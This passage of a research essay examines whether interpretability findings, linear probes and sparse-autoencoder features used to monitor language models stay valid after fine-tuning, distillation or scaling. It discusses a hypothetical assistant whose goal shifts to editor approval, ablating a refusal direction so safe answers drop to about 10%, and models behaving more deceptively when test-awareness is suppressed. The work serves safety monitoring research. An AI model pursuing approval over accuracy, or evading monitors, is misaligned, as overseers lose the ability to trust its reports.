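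So testing features and heads one at a time isn't enough, but that doesn't mean features, algorithms and goals all change together. Benson-Tilsen leaves open whether diasystemic novelty forces changes everywhere, or whether one can "think in two languages at the same time". He also doubts a common example of an ontological crisis, the shift from Newtonian to quantum mechanics. Most people who learn quantum mechanics keep Newtonian mechanics and their everyday sense of how objects move, and use each where it works. An AI that learned physics this way would still have the concepts that defined its old goal.

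In the networks researchers have studied, one of these changes often happens without the others. Attention heads in the Pythia models swapped roles while the algorithm stayed the same. The Sokoban network learned to plan, apparently without changing its goal. Someone who treats cognitive reorganization as a single kind of change could fairly reply that these networks haven't taken the sharp left turn, so we can't learn from them what happens afterwards. But that person would still need a separate argument that the changes happen together.

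Soares's sharp left turn argument depends on treating better thinking and a changed goal as separate changes. If an AI's goal is a free parameter, its way of thinking can improve enormously whatever that goal is.

One proposed test would try to detect diasystemic novelty while it is still forming. Researchers would train a network on activities that reward reasoning about probability, such as gambling games and predictions about simple physical systems. They would have access to only some of the network's internals, and would try to notice the same way of reasoning spreading through many parts of the network before the network used it explicitly. Even this would be an easy case, because the researchers already understand probability, whereas the decoder that Soares criticizes would have to recognize a way of thinking that no human has ever used.

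## Which changes would void an earlier interpretability finding?

Further training can void the assumption that an interpretability finding about one checkpoint also holds for the next. Developers rely on this assumption whenever they monitor a new model with an old probe, and Soares doubts that it would hold after a sharp left turn. Whether it holds depends on what the finding claimed and what changed inside the network. The finding's truth for the original checkpoint isn't affected by later training. For example, heads 6 and 9 of layer 9 will always copy names in the version of GPT-2 small that OpenAI released in 2019.

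### Four kinds of claim

Suppose researchers study an early checkpoint of the writing assistant and report four findings:

1. Presence: a probe on layer 12 can read whether a report is accurate.
2. Algorithm: the assistant compares each sentence of its draft with its source and rewrites the ones that don't match.
3. Intervention: erasing the accuracy direction makes the assistant write false reports.
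4. Absence: the assistant doesn't represent whether the editor is able to check a report.

At a later checkpoint, a finding may simply be false. Only its location may be out of date, because the same mechanism now operates along a different direction or in different components. It may be incomplete, because the mechanism it describes still operates but something else now contributes too. Or it may be true but no longer relevant, because the mechanism has stopped affecting the behaviour that made people care about it.

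If only the location has changed, developers can retrain the probe and keep using it. A finding that is still true but no longer relevant is more dangerous, because testing the finding itself won't reveal the problem. The table shows how each kind of change affects each kind of claim.

| What changed | Presence | Algorithm | Intervention | Absence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New feature | holds | may be incomplete | may be incomplete | false, if this is the feature in question |
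| Relocation or component turnover | outdated in location | outdated in location | outdated in location | holds, but the old evidence is weaker |
| Changed readout | true but irrelevant | false at the last step | false | holds |
| Algorithm replacement | holds, but may be irrelevant | false | usually false | holds, unless the new algorithm needs the property |
| Takeover by another goal | true but irrelevant | holds for skills, false for choices | false | holds for features, false for controlling goals |
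| Abrupt function change alone | holds | holds | holds | holds |

If the assistant develops a new feature that represents whether the editor can check a report, an earlier finding that it had no such feature becomes false. The accuracy probe should keep working, though with some added noise if the new feature's direction overlaps with the probe's. If the assistant now skips the comparison with the source when the editor can't check the report, the earlier description of its algorithm is still correct for reports the editor can check but incomplete overall. Erasing the accuracy direction likewise still ruins the reports the editor can check but has little effect on the others. Researchers who repeated the experiment only on the original kind of report, which the editor can check, would miss this change.

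**Relocation** stops the old tool from working, but the claim remains true. If the representation of accuracy moves to another direction, the old probe fails and erasing the old direction does nothing. If other heads take over the comparison, the circuit diagram lists the wrong parts. But the assistant still represents accuracy, checks its drafts and depends on the result, and researchers can find all of this by searching again. The claim of absence also remains true, but the evidence for it is weaker because a tool fitted to the old directions could miss a property that appeared along a new one.

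When the **readout changes**, the probe stays accurate, but it is wrong to infer the behaviour from it. Laubrock's authorship results looked like this, since the probes still separated the texts while the models' answers got worse. The assistant would still mark the sentences that don't match the source but would no longer rewrite them. The account of the algorithm would be right except for its last step, and erasing the accuracy direction would no longer change the report. The claim that something is absent from the network still holds, because the network represents nothing new.

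**Algorithm replacement.** Suppose the assistant stops checking its drafts and instead builds each sentence by rewording one from the source. The old account of its algorithm is then false, even if the reports are as accurate as before. A probe may still be able to read accuracy from the activations, but erasing the direction it reads would have little effect unless the new procedure also uses that direction. The new procedure could also need a property that the assistant didn't represent before, such as which source sentence it is rewording. An earlier finding that this property was absent would then no longer hold.

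**Takeover by another goal.** If the editor's approval comes to control the assistant's choices, the accuracy probe still works as well as before. The assistant may even keep comparing drafts with sources, because it needs to know which errors the editor would catch. An account of how it checks a sentence can therefore remain true while an account of how it chooses one becomes false, and erasing the accuracy direction no longer has its old effect on the choice. The change may go unnoticed, since editors usually approve of accurate reports. It makes false any claim that accuracy is the only goal controlling the assistant, but it doesn't contradict claims that a feature is absent, because the assistant already represented approval, as models seem to have represented personas before emergent misalignment. In reinterpretation, by contrast, the probe still reads the same state but its label is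 wrong in the new cases.

An abrupt change in a network's function does not by itself void an earlier interpretability finding. A small shift in the weights can swap the network's top two answers while every claim about its features and circuits stays true. A fast change does leave less time to recheck findings that are in doubt for other reasons.

### How far can a direction turn?

Relocation comes in degrees. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, derives how much of it a probe should survive in a simple case. Picture the activations for safe and unsafe requests as two round clouds of points with the same spread, σ, in every direction. Their centres are a distance D apart. A linear probe scores each point by how far it lies along the probe's own direction. If that direction runs from one centre to the other, the average scores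 of the two clouds differ by D. If training then turns the line between the centres by an angle θ while the probe stays where it was, they differ by

D × cos θ

Because the clouds are round, the scores within each cloud are as spread out as before. The probe therefore keeps a share cos θ of the class separation, D/σ. The AUC, or the chance that a random unsafe request scores higher than a random safe one, is then

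AUC = Φ((D/σ) × cos θ / √2)

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. A probe that starts with an AUC of 0.95 would decline like this:

| Rotation θ | Share of separation kept | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 0.95 |
| 17° | 96% | 0.94 |
| 30° | 87% | 0.92 |
| 35° | 82% | 0.91 |
| 60° | 50% | 0.79 |
| 80° | 17% | 0.61 |
| 90° | 0% | 0.50 |

The first 30° of rotation removes only 13% of the separation, while the last 30°, from 60° to 90°, removes 50%. A direction that has turned by 35° is also still clearly related to the original, because two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are nearly always within about three degrees of a right angle.

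With the same numbers, the pace of change affects how much warning developers get. If a direction turns by 80° in total, at 2° per checkpoint, developers who test the old probe at every fifth checkpoint would find that it keeps 98% of the separation at the first test, 94% at the second and 87% at the third. They would have time to retrain it. If the whole turn happened between two tests, their first warning would be that the probe's AUC had fallen to 0.61. In both cases, the original finding about where the direction lies becomes outdated. Developers could time an extra test using the kind of alarm that researchers in developmental interpretability hope to build.

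Tsatsos measured the rotation in four base models with 7 to 32 billion weights. Tsatsos trained the probes on prompts from XSTest, a set of 450 requests in which the safe ones deliberately contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Each probe was then applied, unchanged, to two models derived from its base model, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples curated with a stronger model.

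The direction from safe to unsafe requests turned by 17° to 35°. The probes' AUCs, which were between 0.88 and 0.93 on the base models, changed by −0.011 to +0.027. On a second set of requests, from the OR-Bench benchmark, they changed by −0.015 to +0.053. AUCs could rise because the two classes were slightly easier to separate in the successors.

In the distilled models, the formula predicts that a probe would keep 82% to 86% of the separation available to a freshly trained one. The probes actually kept 88% to 98%. Real clouds aren't round, and part of the rotation may have been in directions that don't affect the probe's output. This pattern comes from only four models, and it didn't hold consistently for the chat models. The size of the rotation also didn't predict the change in AUC, so developers would learn more by testing the old probe than by measuring the rotation.

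However, a probe with a stable AUC can still fail as a monitor, because AUC depends only on how the requests rank, whereas a monitor needs a threshold for raising an alarm. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless but alarming OR-Bench requests on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. The finding that harmfulness is readable still held after distillation, but a score above zero became a less reliable sign of harm. The probes may also be partly detecting the appearance of harm, since on OR-Bench a classifier given only the text reached an AUC of 0.64, close to the weakest probe's 0.67.

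### Moved or gone?

Other probes have survived less well, even after lighter training. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two chat models, one with 2 billion weights and one with 7 billion, to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests that a model should refuse. Duan then updated the models in 12 ways and tested the old probes at six layers. Quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, lowered the AUC by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, lowered it that much in 43% of cases, and fine-tuning a quantized model did so in 54%.

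The damage depended heavily on the property. Across all updates, probes for personal information had a large drop in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes for requests to refuse. The latter were Duan's most durable probes, and they used prompts from XSTest, as did Tsatsos's main test. Tsatsos also chose the layer where the probe worked best, which would help. The two studies are therefore compatible, but Tsatsos's more optimistic results shouldn't set expectations for probes in general.

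Fresh probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance. In a further test, realigning the activations without labelled examples repaired all 111 cases that needed repair. These results fit relocation, since the models still separated the two kinds of input and only the probe's direction was out of date.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) follows a probe through reinforcement learning on a coding reward. The AUC of the probe trained on the base model fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of a probe retrained at each checkpoint fell to 0.792. Retraining recovered only about half of the loss, so the property itself had become harder to read with a linear probe. The paper cautions that the two figures don't separate rotation from lost information, and a property can also become non-linear without disappearing.

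The type of training alone isn't enough to predict the outcome. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos found that other checkpoints trained by reinforcement learning had activations almost identical to the base models', with AUC changing by at most 0.002.

How long a finding lasts depends partly on the tool used to obtain it. The studies so far start from finished models, but Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) tested probes during pretraining in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*. They trained a small non-linear network to read the activations of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights, and predict whether the model would answer a question correctly. The probe from step 200,000 had an AUC of 0.76 at that step and 0.75 at the last checkpoint, where a probe from step 1,400,000 reached 0.78. Using a probe that was 1.2 million steps older therefore lowered the AUC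 by about 0.03. The AUC of a second kind of probe, which adds trained weights to the model itself, fell from 0.67 to 0.57, and linear probes were poor from the start.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the link between activations and success is an invariant property of the model's architecture. The probe could instead have learned which questions are hard, since hard questions tend to stay hard throughout training. An experiment with damaged models gives this reading some support. When Liu and colleagues added random noise to the weights at step 800,000, the model's success rate fell from 50% to 29%, but the probe's average prediction fell only from 52% to 46%, and its AUC hardly changed. A developer could still have relied on the probe's ranking of questions, but would have missed most of the damage by relying on its predicted success rate.

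### A dictionary can fit while its labels fail

Sparse autoencoders raise the same problem for thousands of findings at once, because each labelled entry in an autoencoder's dictionary is a small claim about when a feature is active. Tsatsos recounts that in 2024 Kissane and colleagues applied a dictionary from the base version of Mistral-7B to its chat version. Replacing a layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions preserved 98.85% of the chat model's predictive performance, compared with 99.01% for a dictionary trained on the chat model itself. But the same approach failed on the first Gemma 2B model, whose chat and base versions had unusually different weights.

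Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, repeated the test on six pairs of models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. The base dictionaries did 7% to 8% worse on the chat models. Switching from ordinary text to chats made them about 5% worse, and switching models added only another 2% to 3%.

However, the entries had changed roles. Galichin and colleagues chose words on which the base and chat models' activations clearly differed, then compared which entries were active in each model. The overlap was only 0.1 to 0.5. They call this feature drift, meaning an old feature becomes active in new contexts.

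They then studied refusal in Gemma 2 2B by listing, separately for the base and chat models, the 64 entries whose activity rose most on harmful requests compared with harmless ones. The two lists shared five entries. They combined each list into an approximate refusal direction and removed it from the chat model's activations while the model answered harmful requests. The share of safe answers fell from 100% to about 10% with the chat model's list, but only to about 70% with the base model's. Adding the directions on harmless requests produced refusals about half the time with the chat model's list and less than 5% of the time with the base model's.

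If a researcher had labelled the base model's 64 entries "the features for harmful requests", 59 of those labels would have been wrong in the chat model, even though the dictionary still fitted well. Good reconstruction therefore supports the claim that the old directions exist in the new model, but not claims about when they are active or the effect of removing them. Some of the difference between the lists may be because the two models received the prompts in different formats.

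As in the research on personas, a fixed dictionary has no entry for a feature that fine-tuning creates. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses a fixed dictionary on Gemma 3 1B because a dictionary that doesn't change can't cause changes in its own output. That reasoning is correct, but Galichin and colleagues' 7% to 8% could still contain features that their dictionaries have no entry for.

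### Larger and unrelated models

A successor is often larger than its predecessor, and a probe trained on the old model can't run on activations of a different size. GPT-2 small's activations have 768 numbers, for example, while GPT-2 medium's have 1,024. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) learned a map, a matrix multiplication plus an added constant, from one model's activations to the other's. They tested it on pairs of Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 models.

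Much of what researchers had learned about the smaller model also applied to the larger one. Across eight classification tasks, probes from a Pythia model with 70 million weights did about as well on a model with 160 million as probes trained on the larger model. Results for interventions were mixed. A direction that made Gemma 2 2B answer in a particular language also worked in the 9B model for some languages but hardly worked for others. Features for sentence structure, such as one for the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently. Features for meaning tended to transfer either well or badly, which led Chen and colleagues to suggest that larger models use much of their extra capacity to represent more specific meanings.

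The map can't supply what the smaller model lacks. When Chen and colleagues ran the lower layers of GPT-2 small and the upper layers of GPT-2 medium as one network, its loss was 3.08, almost the same as GPT-2 small's (3.07) and clearly worse than GPT-2 medium's (2.77). A dictionary transferred from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium has a related limit, since it can detect features in at most 768 of the larger model's 1,024 dimensions. It could accurately show everything the two models share and still miss everything the larger one added, so developers couldn't rely on it to confirm that a dangerous feature was still absent.

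Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, moved probes between models with no common ancestor. They describe each input by the angles between its activations and those of several hundred fixed examples, called anchors. This locates the input relative to the anchors instead of by the model's own coordinates, so a probe trained on one model's angles can run on another model without any labels from the second model.

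On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of the above-chance AUC achieved by probes trained on the target models themselves. For predicting the right answer to two-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, AUC fell only from 0.962 with the target models' own probes to 0.959 with transferred ones. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, it fell from 0.891 to 0.725, a loss of more than 40% of the performance above chance. A transferred probe can therefore fail even when a probe trained on the target model reads the property easily.

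### Close relatives

The main objection to this evidence is that the models are closely related. A chat model starts from its base model's weights, and the larger and smaller models within each family share a design and most of their data. Even Bakker and Louizos's models, which varied in size, were all transformers from the same few years. None of the successors came from a leap in capability. Someone who expects a sharp left turn could accept every result above and still predict that the tools will fail when it happens, just as Soares's imaginary brain scanner works on every mammal until one of them invents abstract concepts.

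The objection is strongest for claims that a model lacks something. These experiments mostly test whether an old property is still readable, and they can't show that old tools would detect a concept the earlier model never had. The objection is also strong for claims about algorithms, because hardly any of these studies tested whether a described algorithm survived.

The case for voiding an earlier finding is weaker for properties that the earlier model already represented. Some probes transfer even between models that share no weights. Something those models have in common, perhaps the text they learn from, seems to favour similar representations. A more capable successor could share it too, even if it were trained from scratch by a new method. This gives some reason to expect that a feature for harmful requests would persist in the successor, but much less reason to expect that the feature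 would still control what the system does.

The objection also doesn't justify dismissing the failures, because findings can go out of date without any leap. Duan's probes did so after routine fine-tuning, and Galichin and colleagues' list of features changed almost completely between a base model and its chat version.

AI companies now publish findings about the internals of models that differ more in ability. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* was the company's first safety report to include evidence from mechanistic interpretability. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a "striking leap" in benchmark scores. In one experiment, Anthropic suppressed Mythos Preview's internal representations of being tested, and the model behaved slightly worse.

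Anthropic repeated the experiment on a later release, Claude Opus 4.7, with the same three contrastive vectors (directions found by comparing activations in contrasting situations). Suppressing them increased deception and important omissions slightly more than in previous models, though the effect was still modest. Researchers had to repeat the experiment to learn that the effect had the same direction but a different size.

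A modest effect has two possible explanations. The model's good behaviour may depend little on whether it thinks it is being tested. Or the model may represent being tested partly in ways that the three vectors don't capture, so suppressing those vectors leaves some of its awareness in place. Repeating the same intervention on each new model can't distinguish these explanations, so researchers would also have to search each model for other representations of being tested.
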